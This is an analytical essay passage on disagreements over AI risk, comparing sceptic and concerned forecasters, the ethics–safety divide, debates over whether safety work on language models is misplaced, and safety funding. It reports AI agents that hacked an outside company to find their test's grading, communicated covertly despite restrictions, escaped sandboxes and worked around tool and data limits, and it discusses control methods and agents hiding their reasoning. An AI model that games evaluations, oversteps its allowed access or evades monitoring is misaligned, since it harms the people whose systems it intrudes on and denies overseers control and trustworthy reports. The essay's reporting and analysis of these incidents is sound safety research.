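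This time the researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, including safety researchers. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. The participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. To prepare, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended sessions where they could question AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

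| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
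| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone did not count, although it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed this to governments and the public starting to respond to the risk after GPT-4's release that spring. So the sceptics' arguments may have persuaded almost none of them. The concerned group's arguments also had little effect on the sceptics.

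Misunderstanding can't explain much of this, because in a survey at the end each side summarised the other's best arguments well. The set-up also favoured the concerned side. Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for the project, its staff recommended some of the concerned participants, and the sceptics did the extra reading. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, 80 hours on the project should have shifted the median by more than 0.02 percentage points. This is considerably better evidence than Field's correlation, but there were only 22 participants, and the researchers picked them because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer much from it about experts with milder opinions.

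People don't often switch sides in adversarial collaborations on other subjects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there had been no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

Some expected disagreements turned out not to exist. Nearly everyone thought that AI would surpass people at most economically useful thinking this century. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four disagreements that survived:

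- how long it will take before AI is far beyond people in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every last person would be difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The third explains part of the gap, though it looks like a technicality. The sceptics thought AI was about ten times more likely to kill most of humanity than to cause an existential catastrophe. But even for the milder outcome, the gap was still large: the sceptics put it at 1% and the concerned at 32%.

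Expecting very capable AI and fearing it are evidently separate beliefs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, most of whom saw serious risks in AI that automates AI research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves, while a larger group, mostly academics, accepted that this was possible but weren't much concerned.

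The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 events that might bring the two sides closer by 2030. One of the best candidates was that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

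The effect is so small partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%. She can't consistently believe she has more than a one-in-ten chance of raising her estimate to 1% by 2030, because then her estimate today would already be above 0.1%. An event she thinks very unlikely could still change her mind a great deal.

AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had predicted and five years earlier than the experts had. Some sceptics had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and this faster progress makes that argument look weaker. Progress in mathematics doesn't bear on their doubts about whether an AI would want to kill people and whether it could reach all of them.

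### Which harms come first?

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers is less about probabilities than about which harms deserve attention first.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote most often about discrimination and exclusion, such as biased decisions by software. They were almost alone in studying algorithms that manage workers and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Safety researchers were almost alone in studying AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another, but they wrote most often about badly designed or badly tested systems, including models that work only on the data they were trained on. Ethics researchers who think the safety field is concerned only with extinction are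 therefore wrong about much of its work.

Both fields also worked on malicious use, gaps in regulation and making AI decisions easier to understand, though often for different reasons. For example, a study of why a bank's software rejected a loan application might help both fields. An ethics researcher will want the applicant to get an explanation she can use to contest the decision, while a safety researcher will want to know what happened inside the model so that engineers can predict what it will do next.

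Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two literatures have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They add that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent convergence by making all scientific papers sound the same.

AI safety and ethics researchers still mostly collaborate within their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The split is less complete than that figure suggests, because 51% of the authors with two or more papers had published work that touched on both.

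According to the same study, critics of safety research mainly complain that it takes resources from people whom AI is already hurting, and in effect makes them wait. Critics of ethics research mainly complain that its demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Researchers can answer this complaint about method by being more specific. The complaint about safety research is harder to answer because it is partly about whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses rich countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", especially in poorer parts of the world.

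A safety researcher can reply that a catastrophe would also kill people in poor countries. That is true, but it won't persuade someone who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely, or who believes that society owes more to existing victims than to possible ones.

Many experts don't take sides. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three anonymous rounds, and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The five risks that the panel rated most severe over the next five years included dangerous AI capabilities and weapons, but also false information and the concentration of power. The panel estimated that even if organisations took practical precautions, unemployment and inequality would have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, as would AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

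Saeri and colleagues set a far lower bar for catastrophe than the forecasting project did, so their higher percentages are less alarming than they look. They counted a loss of more than $100 billion, or harm to democracy on a large enough scale, as catastrophic. Their ranking is more useful than their probabilities. It suggests that an expert panel would not divide a safety budget along the line between ethics and safety.

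### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

The complaint about distraction includes a factual claim, that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

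The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. Every group thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones. But in the second of the three experiments, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred, by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. This effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

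The experiments are good evidence that the average newspaper reader can worry about two things at once. However, the critics are mostly concerned about governments, funders and journalists, who have to choose how to use a fixed budget or a single front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments and leaves open whether institutions are being distracted.

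Even if spending on present harms fell, that would not prove that talk of extinction had caused it. Some critics argue that such talk feeds hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made people more interested in investing in AI and the rush to build it made them more afraid. Settling the question would require tracking grants, hiring and legislators' time over several years to see whether ethics work lost out when safety work gained. Until then, it is plausible that safety work takes resources from ethics work where both depend on the same budget, but doubtful that this happens in general.

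### Evidence, burden of proof and values

Most of the dispute over extinction concerns questions that evidence could in principle answer. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present facts and only 11% over values.

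For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues sum up the whole debate as whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can foresee (design) or a process that develops beyond what they can foresee (emergence). Field's tool and agent views differ in much the same way. Podcast guests are an unusual sample and often leave their values unstated, although the researchers tried to reconstruct them. The forecasting project, which gave people weeks to state their values, also found that expectations about AI accounted for much of the disagreement.

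Some of these questions are open to experiment now. Researchers can test whether a model tries to avoid shutdown, or whether training gives it goals that nobody intended. Others, such as whether society would respond in time, may have no clear answer until it is too late to use it. (Whether today's language models belong in this debate at all is a dispute of its own.)

Two people can also agree on all the evidence and still disagree because each thinks the other bears the burden of proof. The sceptics in the forecasting project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They argued that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in turn. If there were five such steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents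 after people arrived. They argued that survival requires a long chain of successes, starting with a solution to alignment. Both arguments use the same arithmetic but reach different answers because they treat different outcomes as the default.

The same disagreement appears in published arguments. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future because nobody has seen an "intelligence explosion" in the sixty years since a statistician first described one. The absence of warning signs is some evidence against a catastrophe, but it is much weaker if the signs would appear only shortly before the danger. The paper's data also end in 2025, before employees of frontier companies warned that the automation of AI research might be close. *Big bang, low bar* takes the opposite approach to the burden of proof, arguing that the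 bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously.

How much proof is enough depends on which mistake would be worse, so no experiment can settle it. People who mainly fear wasting money and frightening the public will demand much stronger evidence before acting than people who mainly fear extinction.

Values play a larger part in the dispute between ethics and safety. Evidence can show how many people biased software harms, and perhaps whether safety funding comes at their expense, but not how to weigh a definite injustice today against a small chance of losing everything. The podcast analysis would largely have missed this dispute, because Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagreed about the same risk, not about which risk should come first.

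The two sides of the forecasting project were closer on how much risk is tolerable than their probabilities suggest. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". A sceptic like that could support safety research without raising their estimate of the danger, but might still need convincing that the research would reduce that danger.

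## Is safety work misplaced for language models?

Most safety researchers study language models because these are the most capable AI systems available to them. Some critics think this is a mistake, even if advanced AI could be dangerous. They argue that a program that predicts text can't want anything, that language models will never lead to human-level AI, or that society can manage them like any other technology. Events in 2026 have weakened all three arguments, and the best-known advocates of the "normal technology" view now ask for more spending on one kind of safety work. It is less clear whether research on today's models will help with much stronger ones, and some of the most worried people in the field doubt it.

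### Three reasons to dismiss the work

The simplest argument that safety work is misplaced starts from the fact that developers train language models to predict text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such a system a "stochastic parrot", because it strings likely words together without attaching any meaning to them. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins reasons similarly about AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act. He writes that AI "cannot think for itself, nor can it take independent actions", and he thinks that people who talk as if it can are helping the companies avoid blame. If he is right, research into how to give a language model good goals makes no sense, because the model cannot have goals of its own.

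Yann LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every field, but he doesn't think language models will get there. He explained why in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with a Google executive (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He argues that an intelligent system needs a world model to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. It can then search for a series of actions that leads to a given result. A pure language model produces one word after another without such a search, and developers have to train it for every situation it may meet. People can ask an endless variety of questions, so it will always meet some that nobody prepared it for, and then, LeCun says, "the system that appeared amazingly smart suddenly looks totally stupid".

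LeCun concludes that work on controlling superhuman AI should wait for the right design. When a departing OpenAI researcher called for such work in May 2024, LeCun replied that people first needed some hint of how to build "a system smarter than a house cat" (Slashdot, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). In the same reply, he compared this to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on the safety of long-haul jets (Business Process Incubator, *Yann LeCun*). He argued that nobody could have done much about jet safety before the turbojet was invented, and that decades of careful engineering then made jets safe. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as saying that "we are discussing the sex of angels" until there is a "semi credible design" for superhuman AI.

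He hasn't softened much since. In January 2026 he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU (2026), where he is a professor. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves gradually, in one field after another, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported his remarks. (LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial stake in being right.)

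The "normal technology" argument is the least dismissive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming anything like a separate species. They argued that much of the harm depends on how people use a system, so much of the protection has to come from outside the model. For example, a model that writes an email asking for bank details can't tell whether its user is a bank or a thief. An email filter or the bank's own checks may have a better chance of stopping the theft.

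### What each claim would justify

These arguments rely on four claims, and people can accept some of them without the others.

| Claim | What it supports, if true | What it gives no reason to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Language models won't become highly capable | Giving low priority to catastrophes caused by language models | Work on fraud, errors and other harms that need no great ability |
| They won't act as agents | Giving up research on their goals and on loss of control | Work on misuse and accidents |
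| Work on them won't transfer to later systems | Studying something else, if later systems are the worry | Work that protects people from today's models |
| Existing engineering and law suffice | Applying known methods instead of paying for new ones | Spending on applying and enforcing them |

The claim that language models have no goals applies to only part of safety work, though it is often used against all of it. A lorry needs brakes even though it has no goals. Someone who fully agrees with Higgins should still want researchers to make it harder for a thief to use a model.

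LeCun's advice to wait depends on two of the claims: that language models are a dead end, and that work on them will be useless for whatever replaces them. If they were a dead end but resembled their successors in some ways, researchers could still learn from them, just as medical researchers learn about people by studying mice.

Only the claim that existing engineering and law are enough would, if true, make research on every kind of harm unnecessary. It therefore needs the most evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves don't believe it.

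### How capable have language models become?

Until recently, most AI researchers shared LeCun's doubts. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce it. Safety researchers were more inclined to agree, averaging 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.4 among academics and 2.3 in industry, though very few safety researchers answered.

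These polls record what researchers believed before the advances of 2026. The first also asked only about "scaling up", which means using the same methods with more data and computing power. Companies have since added new methods, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" could have been right about scaling and still have been surprised by later advances. The respondents' doubts about AGI did not make them careless. In the same poll, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

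In one method that companies added, a language model writes out many possible solutions to a problem, and a second program scores them and picks the best. LeCun calls this a very primitive form of search, and says that systems that do it "are no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). Developers can also train a model on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs and mathematical proofs. The model makes many attempts, and the training adjusts it towards the ones that pass. Because no person has to mark the answers, the model can practise far more.

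Mathematics and software development are also the exceptions LeCun now makes. In Seoul, he said that in other fields today's AI merely reproduces what people already know. He had earlier conceded at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

Those are big exceptions. In mathematics, AI moved beyond Olympiad questions and, in 2026, solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system for about $917. A post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, criticized the announcement because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, Google was vague about how often people had stepped in, and it didn't report checking whether the agents had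 copied public code. The critics still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

In hacking, as in mathematics, it is usually easy to tell whether an attempt has worked. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They had paid too little attention to what researchers call jaggedness: an AI system can be hopeless at one task and excellent at another that looks no harder.

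LeCun may still be right that language models will never match people at everything. His main complaint is that they don't understand the physical world, and a proof in number theory is little evidence of whether a robot could find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. But a system that can't handle physical tasks may still be able to break into a server. Waiting to do safety work would be justified only if language models were too weak to do serious harm. That is a much stronger claim than saying they fall short of AGI, and the results of 2026 are strong evidence against it.

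### Do language models act as agents?

On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a scaffold, that carries out the commands it writes. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the scaffold deletes the file and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. So a system built on a model that only predicts text can still act on other people's computers.

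Most safety questions depend on whether a system keeps finding ways to reach some result when something is in its way. The system doesn't need to want the result. A chess program has no desires, but it will still take a queen that its opponent leaves undefended.

The best-known of several cases in 2026 began in July, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents were trying to find out how the test would grade them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. The attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to cheat for a high score. This is one of the five problems in the 2016 engineering agenda, but researchers could hardly have tested it on this scale at the time.

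OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In August it halted frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for running software that might do damage, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The company's kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The next month OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

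Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes how its model Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported over the summer. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that a Meta model also intruded on another company's systems, so the problem was not limited to one company.

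Higgins argues that OpenAI's agents don't seem to have been restricted when they entered outside databases. That may be true of some of the incidents he discusses, but in September the model left an environment that OpenAI had restricted, and Claude repeatedly worked around restrictions. His complaint about the word "rogue" is better founded. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) makes the same complaint and still treats the incidents as serious.

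LeCun blames the companies. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, adding that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". Much of this criticism is fair. But OpenAI presumably wanted its agents to solve the problems in the test, not to break into another company to look for the marking scheme. LeCun finds it reassuring that an AI will do exactly what people ask, but Stuart Russell gives much the same point as a warning. Building a secure sandbox is also safety work, so LeCun's criticism is a reason to do more of it.

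None of this shows that a model wanted freedom, power or its own survival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score, and in most of the October cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The failed kill switch isn't evidence of resistance either, because switches fail for ordinary reasons. But the failure does count against the view of some experts in Field's survey that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, because that view assumes the switch would work.

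Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives another reason to be careful when inferring a model's motives from its behaviour. It covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. If a model attacks a system that it believes is a practice target, that doesn't show that it would knowingly attack a real one.

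Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe. This is reassuring, but it doesn't mean the misbehaviour rate is four in 481 million. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, so in most of the rest Claude probably had no chance to do anything similar. An earlier search had also missed one of the four cases because it left out a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access.

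Why models escape their sandboxes matters for funding. If insecure sandboxes are the whole problem, the money should go to security engineers. But if training teaches models to get past whatever blocks a task, more capable models will find more ways out, and someone will have to change the training. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could build a convincing imitation of an outside system, tell a model plainly that the system is real and off limits, and vary how much the model's task depends on getting in.

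### Are existing engineering and law enough?

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay responding to the incidents. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and thought too little about what could go wrong while companies are still developing and testing a model. Their original essay had focused on what happens once AI is in wide use.

They still think that the incidents are mainly about security, and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they reject the view, common among security professionals, that AI companies need only apply thirty-year-old methods. They say that keeping increasingly capable agents under control is "not a solved problem". They call for spending on research into better control methods, on turning existing research into tools that companies can use, and on changing companies so that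 staff use them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

All of this is safety work, so Kapoor and Narayanan's remaining disagreement with the safety camp is about which kind to fund. They expect an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment. The incidents partly support this view, because control methods existed and the company hadn't used them. However, many safety researchers expect agents to learn to conceal their reasoning, which would make control harder because it depends partly on noticing when an agent is misbehaving. Someone who puts all the money into control is betting that control methods will keep up with agents' ability to evade them. Kapoor and Narayanan describe themselves as cautiously optimistic about this, provided the investment comes.

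Their optimism rests partly on what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, so society had a chance to react. This is a fair reading of the known cases, but an agent that covered its tracks well wouldn't be among them. Searches like Anthropic's make a large hidden problem less likely, at least at that company, but they would miss anything their designers didn't think to look for.

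Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use ordinary policymaking to make society more resilient, so that an attack does less damage. They are wary of measures that restrict companies before anyone has demonstrated harm, or that bypass the usual democratic process. But they complain that the US federal government is too slow and rigid to do this ordinary work. One of their main arguments is that AI takes a long time to change the economy because firms must reorganise before they can make much use of it, but they concede that criminals don't have to wait for this.

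Critics think they are still too relaxed. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, as the reply's author would too. That may well be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

### When safety work improves the product

People inside the safety field also worry that much of the research on language models improves products without making humanity safer.

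Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about alignment helped to develop the method as a way to teach AI systems what people want. It also turned an erratic text predictor into ChatGPT, which started a commercial race. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, defended it in 2023, arguing that it had sped up AI only modestly and that researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could study the problems it leaves unsolved.

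Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of scores that best captures how the models differ. They treated that mix as a measure of general ability. Then they took a range of safety tests and calculated how closely each one's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

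Scores on several popular safety tests correlated closely with general ability. For TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the correlation was roughly 0.8. A company could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But resistance to deliberate attacks had little to do with ability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't automatically improve as models get more capable.

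The study is dated, because the models it compared are far weaker than those of 2026. It was also open to two objections when it was published. The companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, in which case some of the correlation comes from that training and would disappear if the companies stopped doing it. And a pattern among weak models may not hold among strong ones, since a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer myths but can also lie more convincingly.

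The incidents of 2026 support Ren and colleagues' proposal, even if their correlations are out of date. Models became much more capable, and some used the extra ability to get around restrictions, so good behaviour evidently doesn't come automatically with intelligence. The field may also have moved in the direction they wanted, since most safety papers by 2025 were about attacking, defending and restricting models, the kind of work that looked least like ordinary product improvement in their results.

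Safety research is no worse when customers like the result. Better brakes, for example, also help to sell cars. The overlap between safety and commercial value matters more for deciding who should pay, since a charity adds little by funding work that a company would have done anyway.

### Will the lessons carry over to stronger systems?

Some of the people most afraid of AI agree with LeCun that work on today's models won't help much with superhuman ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a method can work well on a weak system and fail on a strong one, and that people may not live to learn from the first serious failure. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a narrower objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Control researchers mostly try to stop the first very capable systems from deliberately sabotaging their makers. Wentworth thinks disaster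 is more likely to come from systems that aren't scheming but give researchers plausible, wrong answers about how to align much more powerful ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan, however, say that control methods developed on earlier, weaker models would have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, lessons from weaker models have already held through one large jump in ability. But both generations were language models, and the agents in July made little effort to hide. Yudkowsky is concerned about a system that can find weaknesses its guards would never think of, and no experiment on a weaker model can rule that out.

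How well safety research transfers to other AI designs also depends on the method. Limiting which computers an AI system can reach, and recording what it does there, requires few assumptions about how the system works inside, so it could apply to almost any design. But a method that reads a language model's internal calculations might be useless for a system that calculates differently.

As an alternative to language models, LeCun proposes systems that learn how the physical world works and plan their actions to fulfil an objective. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying they should be "controllable and safe by design". He contrasts this with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour). The systems LeCun proposes would be much more like agents than language models are, and somebody would have to write them an objective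 that exactly matches what people want. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that LeCun's proposal had not solved this problem, because nobody knows how to write built-in drives that would reliably make such a system behave well.

If LeCun is right about language models, research on their quirks loses much of its value, but research on how to specify goals becomes more important. His advice to wait for a credible design is also partly out of date, since his own company is now trying to build one.

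The history of jets supports waiting less than LeCun suggests. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two broke up in the air in 1954, and investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, when it was breaking railway carriage axles. Research that began with trains therefore helped investigators explain the crashes, though it hadn't been enough to prevent them.

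The Comet also fits LeCun's description of how technology becomes safe, through "iterative refinement" after failures that hurt some people but leave everyone else able to learn from them. He expects AI to become safe in the same way. Yudkowsky agrees that engineers normally make things safe this way, but he is frightened because he thinks they won't get a second try with a superhuman AI.

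## Who pays for safety research, and why might companies spend too little?

Nobody knows how much the world spends on AI safety research, because the companies that probably spend the most don't publish a total. Philanthropists may give about a billion dollars in 2026, and governments have become large funders, but all of this is tiny compared with spending on AI itself. Economics gives good reasons to expect a company to spend less on safety than society would want, even if its leaders fear what they are building. The shortfall is probably largest in research on rare disasters and on harm to people who aren't customers.

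### What each source pays

Anthropic has published the most precise figure of any frontier company. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure leaves out salaries, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. It could understate the effort, because a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour may use very little computing power.

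Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be smaller, since the company also serves customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. If all of that 73% had gone to research and development, safety would have received a little over 4% of the total, but the 73% also includes compute for free users and the company's internal use of its models.

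The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company also says there that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic explained its method so that other companies could publish their own numbers. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published a comparable share, and no frontier company is known to publish its safety spending in dollars.

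The public may not learn much even when a company gives outside evaluators access to its data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could help rivals. The assessment covered the speed of AI research, not safety budgets, but a company might well object to publishing a detailed account of its safety work for the same reason.

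OpenAI reports that its new system for monitoring the riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If the system covered a tenth of the company's work, it would add 2% to the total compute cost.

More is known about philanthropy, but most of the table's figures for it come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based on public statements and a fair amount of guesswork.

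| Source | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% | Share of research compute in one week of July 2026 |
| OpenAI and Google | No known total | – |
| Coefficient Giving | More than double its 2025 total | AI safety grants in 2026, the most from any philanthropic funder |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | About $177 million | Money directed to reducing AI risk, January to June 2026 |
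| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $1 billion | Planned giving in 2026 to all its causes, including life sciences |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | Up to $100 million | Planned giving in 2026, perhaps including causes other than AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Planned grants, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI |
| UK government | £100 million | Initial funding, announced in 2023, for what became the AI Security Institute |
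| Canadian government | C$50 million | Five years of its AI safety institute, announced in 2024 |
| Nvidia | $250 million | Five years of computing for UK researchers |
| Venture capital | About $268 million | Investment in safety start-ups, on which investors expect a return |
| Universities | No known total | – |

According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding for safety work overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and the US National Science Foundation began to fund it. Philanthropy may have caught up since then. Longview directed almost three times as much money in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

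Nvidia is contributing computing capacity rather than cash (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026), so laboratories can't use the contribution to hire people.

Adding up the table's rows would count some money twice, because funders give to one another. Including the budgets of the organisations that do the research would count even more of it twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research non-profit, so part of that $30 million is already in the table. University budgets would cause the same problem, since much of their research money comes from governments and foundations.

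### How small is it?

Safety research is clearly no longer a small field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. In 2025, FAR.AI alone secured a sum in the middle of that range.

Spending on AI has grown much faster in absolute terms than funding for safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). That averages more than $1.4 trillion a year, so $1 billion of philanthropy in a year would equal about seven cents for every $100 companies spend on scaling AI.

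Comparisons like this, often used to show that the world neglects safety, exaggerate the neglect. Most of the trillions will presumably be spent on chips, buildings and electricity, while safety grants pay mainly for people. The $7 trillion also includes the companies' own safety work. It would be better to compare safety research with other AI research, so Anthropic's 6% is more informative, even though it covers one week at a company that emphasizes safety more than most.

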